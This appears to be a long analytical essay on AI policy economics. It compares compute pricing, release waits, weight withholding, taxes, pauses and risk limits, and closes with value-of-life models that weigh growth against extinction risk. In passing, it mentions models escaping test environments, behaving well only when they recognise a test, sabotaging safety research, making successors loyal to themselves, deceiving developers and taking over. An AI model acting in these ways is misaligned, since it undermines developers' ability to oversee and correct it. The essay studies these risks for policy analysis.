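The left side is how fast safety declines as a developer puts more compute into performance, and the right side is how fast safety improves as the developer puts more compute into safety. So making compute more expensive helps only when performance grows faster than safety as developers scale up.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and compute becomes so expensive that a developer buys a quarter as much for both performance and safety. Its performance halves. The cut in safety compute alone would also halve s, but a less capable system is easier to make safe. If θ is 1.5, s rises from 4 to about 5.7, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80 to 85 percent. If θ is 0.5, s falls to about 2.8 and the chance falls to 74 percent.

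Jensen and colleagues checked this rule by solving the model for many sets of parameter values but did not prove it in general. They have little evidence about which case applies to AI. They cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger, but a chatbot's polite refusals are weak evidence of whether people could control a system far more capable than they are. They also measure the chance of avoiding disaster rather than social welfare. Even when more expensive compute makes AI safer, users get worse products, and their loss could outweigh the gain in safety.

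### Should the cautious developer pay less?

A government might instead lower the price of compute for one developer. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough discount brings the chance of a disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete, which leaves the winner free to be careful. But a small discount can make a disaster more likely, because rivals take less care in order to keep up.

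Jensen and colleagues find that whether a discount should go to the more cautious developer depends on how much the two developers disagree about safety. They define a cautious developer as one that thinks safety is hard to achieve, and assume that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the rival thinks safety is much easier to achieve, giving the discount to the cautious developer is better. If their beliefs differ only moderately, giving it to the rival may be better.

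Mckay Jensen, the paper's lead author, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in his online notes *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*. If a government must charge one developer more for compute, he writes, it should usually charge the cautious one more. Unlike in the first case, he defines a cautious developer as one that would lose more in a disaster, and he assumes that any developer can cause a disaster, including those that lose the race.

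Both changes weaken the case for helping the cautious developer. A losing developer that cuts corners to keep up now endangers everyone, so pushing it further behind is risky. And when costs rise, a developer with a lot to lose in a disaster cuts its safety work less than a careless one does. In the notes, charging the cautious developer more is safer whether θ is 0.5 or 1.5, and even if that developer is also better at safety work. There are exceptions. For example, if the cautious developer is also better at improving performance, it should pay less when θ is in a middle range.

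The paper's appendix also analyzes caution as the notes define it and reaches largely the same conclusions, so the two sources conflict less than they first seem to. But before choosing which companies to help, a government would need to know why a company is cautious and how dangerous a failing rival could be. Jensen concludes in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. He expects a discount for developers that pass a safety audit to work better.

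### Mandatory waits and minimum standards

Yijiashun Qi of the University of Michigan argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) that a mandatory wait before release makes AI models worse and less safe. Qi describes the preprint as preliminary and incomplete, and it has not been peer reviewed.

In Qi's model, two firms each decide when to release a product that gets better and safer the longer the firm develops it. The first to release gets 70 percent of the market. Each firm therefore releases early to avoid coming second, and social welfare is negative because the products do more harm than good. The table treats the model's unit of time as one year.

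| Policy | Months of development | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory wait of 2.3 months | 2.3 | −1.14 |
| No policy | 4.6 | −0.59 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 9.4 | 0.11 |
| Binding voluntary commitments | 29 | 0.70 |
| Best minimum standard | 32 | 0.71 |

The wait begins when a firm announces that its model is ready, and the firm cannot change the model after that. Qi claims that each firm will announce 2.3 months earlier to keep the same release date, and so release a less finished model. A minimum standard avoids this, because a firm gains nothing by rushing out a model it is not allowed to sell. The tax closes only about half of the welfare gap, since firms still want to release first.

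However, the claim about the compulsory wait does not follow from Qi's equations. A wait of length Δ multiplies a firm's payoff by exp(−rΔ), where r is the discount rate, regardless of when the firm announces or whether it leads or follows. The factor therefore cancels out of the firm's choice of when to announce. Both firms should still announce after 4.6 months and then release the same models 2.3 months later, so the wait would postpone the product without making it worse.

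Qi's warning could still apply if something outside the model fixed the date. Suppose a government will choose its AI supplier on 1 June, and every model must first spend two months in review without changes. Companies would have to submit the versions they had on 1 April. Qi also acknowledges that the wait makes models better if firms may keep improving them during it. In the example, two more months of work would cut the harm by nearly a third. A rule like Amodei's suggested waiting period should therefore let a developer keep fixing its model, with new tests of the changed version.

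The result for minimum standards is more secure, but it assumes that a regulator can measure quality. Qi notes that European bodies have struggled to agree on technical standards for the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't know what the standard requires may have to wait. Firms can also release products earlier in countries that the standard doesn't cover.

### Restraints that bind only some developers

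When a rule slows one developer, some of its customers and investors may move to others. Suppose the rule prevents 20 units of risky activity at one company, and its rivals take over 60 percent of that activity, or 12 units. If the rivals are equally careful, total danger still falls. If their activity is twice as dangerous per unit, they add the equivalent of 24 units and the total rises. In general, the rule reduces danger if

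ℓ × k < 1

where ℓ is the fraction that moves to rivals and k is how dangerous the rivals are compared with the company that the rule binds.

The fraction ℓ can even be negative, as in Gan's model, where one lab's slowdown led its rivals to slow down too. Qi reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause, and that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. Kaplan's claim is too strong if Gan's model is roughly right, although the lab that slowed would still bear most of the burden.

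A rule can also cover only some of the companies that build a product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. In this model, weak rules can leave the final product less safe than no rules. Suppose that without rules, the general developer does 6 units of safety work and the specialist does 2. A law then makes the specialist responsible for ensuring a total of at least 7. The general developer could now do only 1 unit and leave the other 6 to the specialist, so the total falls from 8 to 7. Suitable standards for both companies can prevent this, and can even leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

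### Who does withholding a model delay?

A developer can restrict a model by keeping its weights private, so that people can use it only through the developer's service. Attackers may get around this by stealing the weights, copying the model's behaviour or using a foreign model. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks whether the restriction then delays defenders more than attackers.

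In Commey's model, skilled attackers find a substitute at rate λ_S and defenders find one at rate λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D. A group with rate λ still has no substitute after t years with probability exp(−λt). Releasing the weights therefore adds an expected capability of

q × exp(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. The table shows the gain from release after one year, with q set at 1 for defenders.

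| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Defenders' average wait | Usefulness to attackers | Added to attackers | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 17 months | 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 5 years | 8 months | 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 6 months | 2 years | 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the first row, release helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers would probably have found a substitute anyway. In the second, restriction mostly delays attackers. In the third, attackers find substitutes quickly, but they can do so much with the model that release still helps them more than it helps defenders.

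Release also helps a third group, opportunistic attackers, who gain nearly the full value of the model because they lack the skill to find a substitute. Safeguards built into the weights may stop many of them, though skilled attackers can remove these safeguards. Because release is irreversible, Commey also adds a one-time loss for any lasting harm.

A middle course is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. The head start succeeds only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, and attackers need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then succeeds about 11 percent of the time, and so does an unlimited one. With Commey's baseline numbers, defenders need less than five months on average, and the best head start, about 1.7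 years, succeeds about 72 percent of the time.

Early access for defenders ranks first under the baseline numbers, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, release with safeguards is best in 44 percent, early access in 31 percent, continued restriction in 18 percent and release with minimal safeguards in 7 percent. These shares depend on which inputs Commey considered, so they are not probabilities. When Commey widens the input ranges, continued restriction is best in 32 percent of cases, almost as often as release with safeguards.

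The Hugging Face incident is one example of restrictions hampering defenders. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI services would not process the malicious commands, so they used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Commey also cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. This suggests that restricting one model may cause only a short delay, but it doesn't show how long the delay would be for particular attackers or defenders.

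The argument is strongest for a model whose equivalent is already available elsewhere. It is much weaker for the first model with a dangerous new ability, because attackers then have no alternative except theft. Commey also studies only existing models, so the results do not show whether developers should build more capable ones more slowly.

### Flat taxes, capability taxes and standards

The design of a restraint can matter as much as its strength. Suppose a developer can release one of three versions of a model. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

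| Version | Developer's profit | Customers' gain | Expected harm to others | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Powerful, untested | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Powerful, tested | 22 | 30 | 5 | 47 |

Without a policy, the developer releases the powerful version untested. A flat tax on every release does not change which version it prefers, because the tax adds the same cost to each. If the tax exceeds $30 million, the developer releases nothing and society loses the chance of a good product.

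A capability-dependent tax applies only to the powerful versions. A tax below $20 million changes nothing, but a higher one makes the developer switch to the weak version, which lowers social value from 20 to 19. The developer never chooses to test, because testing does not reduce the tax.

A tax equal to the expected harm would work. The untested version would lose $10 million after tax, and the tested one would earn $17 million. A standard requiring tests of powerful models would also work, without the government having to put a price on the harm. So would a $15 million tax on powerful models that exempts tested ones, similar to the audit discount Jensen suggests.

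A safety standard gives a developer no reason to go beyond the minimum, while a tax on harm rewards every further improvement. But a government can tax harm only if it can estimate that harm, and an estimate of catastrophic risk may be badly wrong. A standard is safer when the regulator has better evidence about which precaution works than about how much the precaution is worth.

Many actual proposals for AI taxes have other aims. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) want to protect government revenue and workers from the effects of automation. They propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. At a rate of 10 percent, the government would collect 10 cents for each $1 a customer spends. The tax would cover only final consumption, so sales between businesses would be exempt.

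*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a tax on suppliers generally raises the price buyers pay, lowers the price sellers receive, and reduces AI activity. A token tax would therefore discourage harmless uses along with harmful ones. It would also miss the activity that worries Amodei most, an AI company using its own model to develop the next one, because that use involves no sale to a final consumer.

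A tax on computing operations could reach that research. Irwin and colleagues object that if engineers halve the operations needed for the same work, the tax bill halves although the AI is just as useful. The AI would also be just as dangerous, so a government that wanted to keep discouraging a given level of capability would have to raise the rate as algorithms improved. Either tax would be hard to collect from companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, and some developers might move to countries with lower taxes.

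### When an imperfect restraint still helps

The three failures and the movement of activity to rivals fit into one condition. A small restraint on some developers raises welfare if

H + R − B > ℓ × (H′ + R′ − B′)

The left side is society's gain when the developers bound by the rule reduce their activity by one unit. The right side is the loss from the fraction ℓ of that unit that moves to rivals, with H′, R′ and B′ measured for those rivals.

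Suppose the rule covers a dangerous kind of research, with an uncounted harm of 20, a gain of 3 taken from rivals and an uncaptured benefit of 10. Each unit avoided then raises welfare by 13 (20 + 3 − 10). If the same research does twice as much harm elsewhere, each unit that moves there lowers welfare by 33, so the restraint helps as long as less than about 39 percent of the activity moves. If the uncounted harm were only 5, as in the first example, each unit avoided would lower welfare by 2, so the restraint would do harm even if nothing moved.

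A restraint is thus more likely to help if it targets very dangerous activities that bring outsiders few benefits, and if it covers most of the developers who could take over the work. A rule that makes an activity safer can raise welfare more easily than one that only reduces the activity, because it lowers H while keeping most of B. For example, a testing requirement that cuts the harm per unit from 20 to 8 at a cost of 4 is worth 8 a unit if the full benefit of 10 continues. Stricter rules need a larger margin, because each further step sacrifices more valuable work and gives developers more reason to leave.

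## How much safety a month of delay buys

During a one-month pause, researchers can learn things that make every later system safer, but people also spend another month exposed to existing systems.

Suppose the rest of AI development carries a cumulative hazard of 1, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, and existing systems carry a hazard of 0.01 a month. If a month of safety research removes 5 percent of all later hazard, a month's pause cuts that hazard by 0.05 and adds 0.01 from existing systems, so it lowers the total risk. If the research removes only 0.5 percent, the pause cuts later hazard by 0.005, less than the 0.01 it adds, and so raises the total risk.

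Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, states the condition as

mA > w

Here m is the rate at which a month of research reduces later hazard, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard during a pause. Gan credits the condition to a 2021 model by Damon Binder and to Bostrom's work on timing. In Gan's version, m also depends on how much computing power goes to safety research during the pause, and the regulator does not know how productive that research is.

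A pause that lowers risk can still lower welfare, because it postpones benefits. By the break-even test for delay, if only the gains from AI are at stake, a month's delay raises welfare when mA − w exceeds the monthly discount rate. In the first example, the pause raises the chance of success by about 4 percent in relative terms, while discounting at 3 percent a year lowers the value of the gains by 0.25 percent, so the pause is clearly worthwhile.

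### The AI Futures Project's proposal

The AI Futures Project lists four ways for the US government to slow development, starting with the easiest to carry out. The first is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. The second requires companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety, as described earlier, and another on serving customers, for example 25 and 70 percent. The third bars companies from using a model in AI research until some months after it finishes training, perhaps nine. The fourth limits the risk each company may create, for example to a 1 percent existential risk per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate it.

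The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best option if a government can run it well, because it rewards any precaution that works. A company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself should withdraw that model, not just train the next one more slowly. But the limit depends on the assessors' judgement, so a hostile government could abuse it more easily than a fixed share of computing power.

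The proposal illustrates the risk limit with a highly uncertain worked example. At full speed, AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every intellectual task in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the limit in place, that chance falls to about 40 percent while the US stays ahead of China. According to the proposal, this means limiting the risk from each of three companies to roughly 1 percent a month.

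Total risk keeps growing under a monthly limit. If three companies each ran a risk of exactly 1 percent a month, their combined risk would reach 40 percent after 17 months and 59 percent after 30. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even 1 percent is extremely high, and cites for comparison the US aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

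### From a judgement to a monthly figure

Gan builds his numerical scenario on this example. He treats the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, during which the lab keeps using 5 percent of its computing power for safety research. This requires each month of this ordinary safety research to remove 8.3 percent of every later hazard (m = 0.086).

The 8.3 percent is therefore the original guess in another form, so it adds no evidence. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that the risk would fall only to 60 percent, the same method would have given 3.6 percent. As Gan stresses, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

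His formulas give the following results for a one-month pause at different points in the 18 months.

| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard the research removes (mA) | Hazard of waiting (w) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
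| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A month of delay is worth more early on, because nearly all the danger still lies ahead and the existing model is almost harmless. A pause at the start lowers the risk even if a month of research removes only 0.17 percent of later hazard, whereas at month 15 the research has to remove about 5 percent. The productivity of safety research therefore has very little effect on whether an early pause helps but a large effect on whether a late one does.

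Both results rely on assumptions about the early models. Gan places three quarters of the danger in roughly the last three months, and he assumes that everything researchers learn from the first model still applies to the last one.

### Early, late or just before deployment

The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down late in AI development. It argues that going too fast is most dangerous then, and that AI systems will be capable enough by then to help with safety research. Bostrom gives similar reasons for his advice to develop quickly and pause before full deployment.

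The table shows that, if nothing else changes, research must be about 1.9 times as productive by month 15 for a month's pause then to save as much as one at the start. That could easily happen if better models speed up safety work.

A year-long pause, by contrast, removes more hazard if it starts immediately than if it starts in month 15. If the lab stops capability research for the first 12 months and moves the freed computing power into safety, it removes 1.23 of the total hazard of 1.39, and the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. By month 15 only 1.05 is left, so a pause starting then can remove no more than that, however productive research has become.

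Waiting to pause looks better if early knowledge goes out of date. Gan considers a case in which research becomes three times as productive over the period, but only half of what researchers know at the start still applies at the end. The best time to begin a year-long pause is then just after month 9. Starting then lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting immediately, so choosing the best month matters far less in this case than pausing at all.

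A pause just before deployment makes sense only if developers can contain the finished system while they study it. In the table, waiting at month 17 does more than three times as much harm as good, because the model is already dangerous before its successor exists. Several companies have disclosed that their models reached beyond their test environments, so developers cannot assume containment will work.

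Governments also have practical reasons to start limiting AI development early. The AI Futures Project recommends strong limits from around when AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether strong limits would be good today, but they all favour trying out moderate ones now, because a government that waits may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after companies have passed more dangerous ones.

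### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Labs may keep adding chips while they pause capability research. In Gan's scenario, their computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that pauses for a year has four times as much when it resumes. If it then devotes the same share of its computing power to capability research as before, it partly catches up, and a year-long pause at the start delays the final milestone by only about five months.

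Catching up can lower the risk in this model, because the lab spends less time with each dangerous AI model. If safety research achieved nothing, a year-long pause at the start would still cut the risk from 75 to about 70 percent. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk.

This result depends on the assumption that moving to a more capable model is no more dangerous when a lab does it quickly. If haste causes mistakes, rushing after a pause could undo the pause's benefit. The AI Futures Project worries about this most with international agreements, which could leave a large stock of unused computing power and lead to very fast development if they collapsed.

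A lab can avoid the rush after a pause by giving capability research a smaller share of its computing power. After a year's pause, an eighth is enough to follow the original schedule exactly 12 months late, compared with half before the pause. The lab can use the rest for safety or customers. A rule for a pause should therefore also cover what companies may do when it ends.

A permanent limit on the research share has a different weakness in that it slows every step, so the lab spends longer with every model. If safety research achieved nothing, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points.

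### Can a risk limit and a deadline both hold?

Gan asks when a government can guarantee both that monthly risk will stay low and that a rival will not overtake the country. He caps the hazard at 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. He allows 12 months of delay because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. Development may therefore take at most 30 months.

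Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the limit. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if the lab put all its computing power into safety, so the whole process would take at least 17.2 months.

That fits within the 30 months, but only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. If it were half as productive, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

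More computing power helps only to a limited extent. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 100 percent makes learning 2.7 times as fast, because each extra chip adds less than the one before and because some learning, such as watching how existing models behave, needs no dedicated chips.

Gan describes a policy that keeps both promises whenever productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. The lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety. From month 12 to month 30, it follows the full-speed schedule a year late, using an eighth of its computing power for capability research and the rest for safety. When productivity is 0.69 times the assumed level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed example. When productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times that level, it is unknown whether any policy would keep both promises.

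Customers receive nothing for those 30 months, so they lose all the value of AI services over the first two years. Over five years they lose only 13 percent, because computing power and quality grow so fast that most of the value comes after month 30. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43 percent.

The 13 percent loss is probably an underestimate, because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months under any rule, but a company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for the chips. A less extreme policy is available if the government can rule out productivity below the assumed level. The lab then needs only 7.5 months of pure safety work and can afterwards give 39 percent of its computing power to customers. The chance of catastrophe is still 8 percent, and the five-year loss falls to 4.1 percent,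 although customers still lose about half the value of the first two years.

The required productivity stays the same when Gan lowers the starting risk from 75 percent to 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because he tightens the risk limit in proportion. If he left the limit unchanged, a government starting from a lower risk could meet it much more easily.

### The same year of delay under different rules

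Gan also compares the AI Futures Project's options. Every rule in the table delays at least one milestone by a year, except the last, which causes no delay. The entries show how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75 percent risk, and a negative number means the risk rises.

| Rule | Assumed productivity | Half of it | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 34.7 | 15.3 |
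| Pause, with freed computing power used for safety | 54.8 | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | 12.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Only older models for AI research | 6.8 | −6.4 | −12.1 |
| Limit on monthly hazard | 10.5 | −20.8 | −24.5 |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 29.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 |

At the assumed productivity, a pause is worth more than four times as much if the lab uses the freed computing power for safety. The AI Futures Project's simplest option gives up most of that benefit because all the computing power goes to customers. The project would like to require a minimum amount of safety research during the pause, but it expects regulators to have trouble telling safety research from capability research.

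The last row shows that extra safety spending, without delaying AI, achieves about half as much as the minimum shares, so it can replace part of a delay. It is a safety cost because users get poorer service in the meantime.

The limit on monthly hazard does badly because the lab in this comparison slows down only when it reaches the limit. By then its models are already dangerous, and slowing down means spending more months with them. The poor result comes from how the lab complies, since the policy of learning first meets a similar limit with far less total risk. Gan also leaves out precautions other than safety research and slowing down, such as withdrawing a suspicious model. Those precautions are the AI Futures Project's main reason for preferring a risk limit.

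### The case for a pause of a few years

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, starts his discussion of delay in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* with an ideal world in which governments can begin and end a pause sensibly. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

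Carlsmith thinks each year of delay could easily reduce AI risk enough to offset that year's other existential dangers for the first few years, when researchers can make the easiest discoveries, but perhaps not for decades. It also becomes harder as AI risk falls. If the risk is 1 percent and a year's work removes a tenth of it, the gain is 0.1 percentage points, which only just offsets the other dangers. He therefore objects when advocates of a pause demand something close to proof of safety before development resumes.

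Carlsmith would replace the single long pause with repeated checks. Each new level of AI would need approval, and the standard for approval could change if unapproved projects were catching up. Repeated checks suit Gan's condition because the danger ahead, the danger of waiting and the productivity of research all change with each new model. Carlsmith also wants researchers to keep working on real AI systems during any pause. A complete shutdown could stop the research that would make the delay worthwhile.

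Like Barnett, Carlsmith expects better algorithms to limit how long a pause can last. He cites an estimate that they halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. This progress might slow during a pause because researchers could run fewer experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research.

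Inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a small group improving algorithms. Carlsmith still concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably maintain a pause for at least a few years, and he believes those first years would be the most valuable.

### Does safety research improve with better models?

Amodei's case for slowing now rests partly on the claim that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Carlsmith also puts great weight on AI systems that do alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. The claim is plausible, since a more capable model shows faults that a weaker one could not and can also run experiments. But Gan is right that this reason for optimism does not give regulators a number they can use.

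More research output does not always reduce danger. An AI system may complete experiments quickly when it has a clear score to improve, but nobody has a reliable score for whether people could control a system far more capable than they are. AI systems that do safety research must also be trustworthy. The AI Futures Project wants companies to use only older models for AI research, partly to delay the day when a model could sabotage the work or make its successor loyal to itself.

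The same models also speed up capability research. In Gan's main scenario, they make capability research ten times as fast by the end, for the same computing power, but do not make safety research any more productive. That may be too pessimistic. The minimum shares lower the risk by 59 points in this scenario. They would lower it by 71 if safety research also benefited from the growing supply of computing power, but by 47 if half of what researchers learned failed to carry over to the final models.

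### What a useful measurement would look like

The most useful evidence would show how much a month of safety research reduces danger and how much of that protection remains in a stronger model, but existing assessments do not provide it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has published a risk report based on access to several companies, but the AI Futures Project notes that the report contains no numerical estimate of risk.

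Researchers could count small failures, such as how often AI agents leave the environment they are permitted to work in, because nobody can count global catastrophes. They could test a model before and after six months of safety work. If each month removes 8.3 percent of the remaining danger, 100 failures should fall to about 60. They could then apply the same methods to a more capable model to see how much of the improvement remains. Running the project with and without the newest AI assistants would show whether better models make safety research more productive.

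Gan's two promises would need a precise measurement. His policy of learning first works if a year of ordinary safety research cuts later hazard by at least 51 percent, and no policy works if the cut is below 45 percent. Telling a 51 percent cut from a 45 percent cut would take roughly a thousand failures in the original model. Models that recognise a test and behave well during it could make the result unreliable, and a method that prevents small failures might not stop a model that plans carefully to deceive its developers.

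A much rougher measurement could show whether an early pause is worthwhile at all. In Gan's scenario, with only the gains from AI at stake and a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a month's delay at the start is justified if the research done in that month removes only about a third of a percent of later hazard.

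## How the answer depends on the value of life, wealth and future people

People who agree on the risks of AI, and on exactly how much a month of delay would reduce them, could still disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile, because they can weigh its effects very differently. A delay protects lives, including some that may not begin for centuries, but it postpones wealth and medicine.

### How much risk is growth worth?

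In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a planner should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, and the annual chance of extinction is d. Switching it off ends both the growth and the danger, and people keep the living standard they have reached.

Jones bases the value of life on what Americans pay to avoid danger. This puts a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the yearly consumption per person of about $40,000. He first assumes *logarithmic utility*, which means each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The utility of a year at today's living standard, u, is then 6.

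Another year of AI adds g to the utility of every later year, but it puts all those years at risk. After T years of AI, each later year is worth u + gT, so the expected loss is d(u + gT). The planner should stop when this loss equals the gain, g, which happens at

T = 1/d − u/g

If growth is 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent a year, T is 100 − 60 = 40 years. This planner accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction, 1 − exp(−0.4), in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption.

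The answer is very sensitive to the annual risk, d. At 1.5 percent, it is best to run the AI for about seven years, and above 1.67 percent the planner never switches it on. Jones says he made up his risk figures, so the 40-year result illustrates the trade-off and is not a recommendation.

The model also assumes that nothing besides AI makes people richer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online article for effective altruists, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year when the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15, because the gain from AI is smaller and the loss from extinction is larger.

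### When more wealth stops helping

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit. It is the γ = 1 case of a more general form that economists often use, in which the curvature parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The table uses growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent a year.

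| γ | Utility today | Utility at ten times today's consumption | Highest possible utility | Best run, years | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.3 | No limit | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 7 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would improve life by only a sixth, while extinction would destroy all of it.

In a second model, the planner decides once whether to launch the AI, and all the danger comes at launch. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10 percent a year instead of 2. The highest extinction risk worth taking is 35 percent when γ is 1.01 (almost logarithmic utility), 4.9 percent when γ is 2 and 1.9 percent when γ is 3. If the AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, the limits for γ of 2 and 3 would rise only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, but a planner with exactly logarithmic utility would accept any risk short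 of certain extinction. Jones finds that last conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses γ above 1.

Philip Trammell, cited in the extension, objects to a fixed limit on utility because the best life money can buy improves as people invent things. The richest person alive a thousand years ago could not buy an antibiotic. If AI raises the limit as well as moving people towards it, these models understate its benefits.

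The right value of γ may also differ between people. When γ is 2, Jones's formula implies that a year of life is worth 13 years' consumption to someone who consumes twice the average, and 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the average. The poorer person would gain from 10 percent growth at any risk below 4 percent a year, but the richer one would gain only at risks below about 0.8 percent. This assumes that AI makes everyone richer at the same rate. If the gains went mainly to people who are already rich, the poor would have much less reason to accept the risk.

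### What longer lives change

An AI that speeds up growth might also cure diseases. Jones considers a case where it halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest risk worth taking then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when γ is 3.

Most of this increase comes from longer lives rather than greater wealth. The model discounts future well-being at 2 percent a year, and deaths account for 1 point of that. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more. For that gain alone, a planner would accept a risk of up to 25 percent, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, so high curvature barely weakens this argument for AI.

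This argument holds only if the longer lives depend on the dangerous AI. If ordinary medicine, or an AI built only for medical research, would halve the death rate anyway, the tolerable risk when γ is 2 falls back to 4.3 percent. In slides from August 2025, Jones raises the possibility of concentrating on narrow systems like the medical one.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person faces the same danger in both cases, but only the first can end humanity. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, a view that would lower the tolerable risk.

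### A planner who prefers no transformative AI

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach far more cautious results in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They study *transformative AI*, which does every economically valuable task better than people. They compare a world where it takes over the main decisions with a world without it, where the economy grows at 1.75 percent a year. The table uses their results for AI-driven growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent. The last column is for a world where extinction is certain but comes later.

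| Curvature | Highest tolerable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest tolerable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(The paper's text gives the third figure in the middle column as 0.0028 percent, but its table gives 0.28 percent.) Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature above 1, in line with most of the empirical estimates they cite. If the curvature is 2, a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction is enough for the planner to reject transformative AI at every growth rate and discount rate they consider.

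These results depend heavily on the value placed on life. They assume that utility is zero at the lowest consumption on which people can survive, and the figures in the paper's tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With a utility curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's paper. At consumption of $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million, far more than people's own choices suggest. With Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged, the tolerable risk at the same curvature rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

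So curvature alone does not explain their near-total refusal of risk. A planner with Jones's value of life would still reject a 20 percent risk in this case but accept a 10 percent risk.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge another weakness, which Jones's models share. Economists estimate curvature partly from how people spread their spending over time, and nobody knows whether the same number applies to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They also note that the decision may be made by a few political leaders or chief executives, who may be much less averse to risk than everyone else.

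### Counting future people

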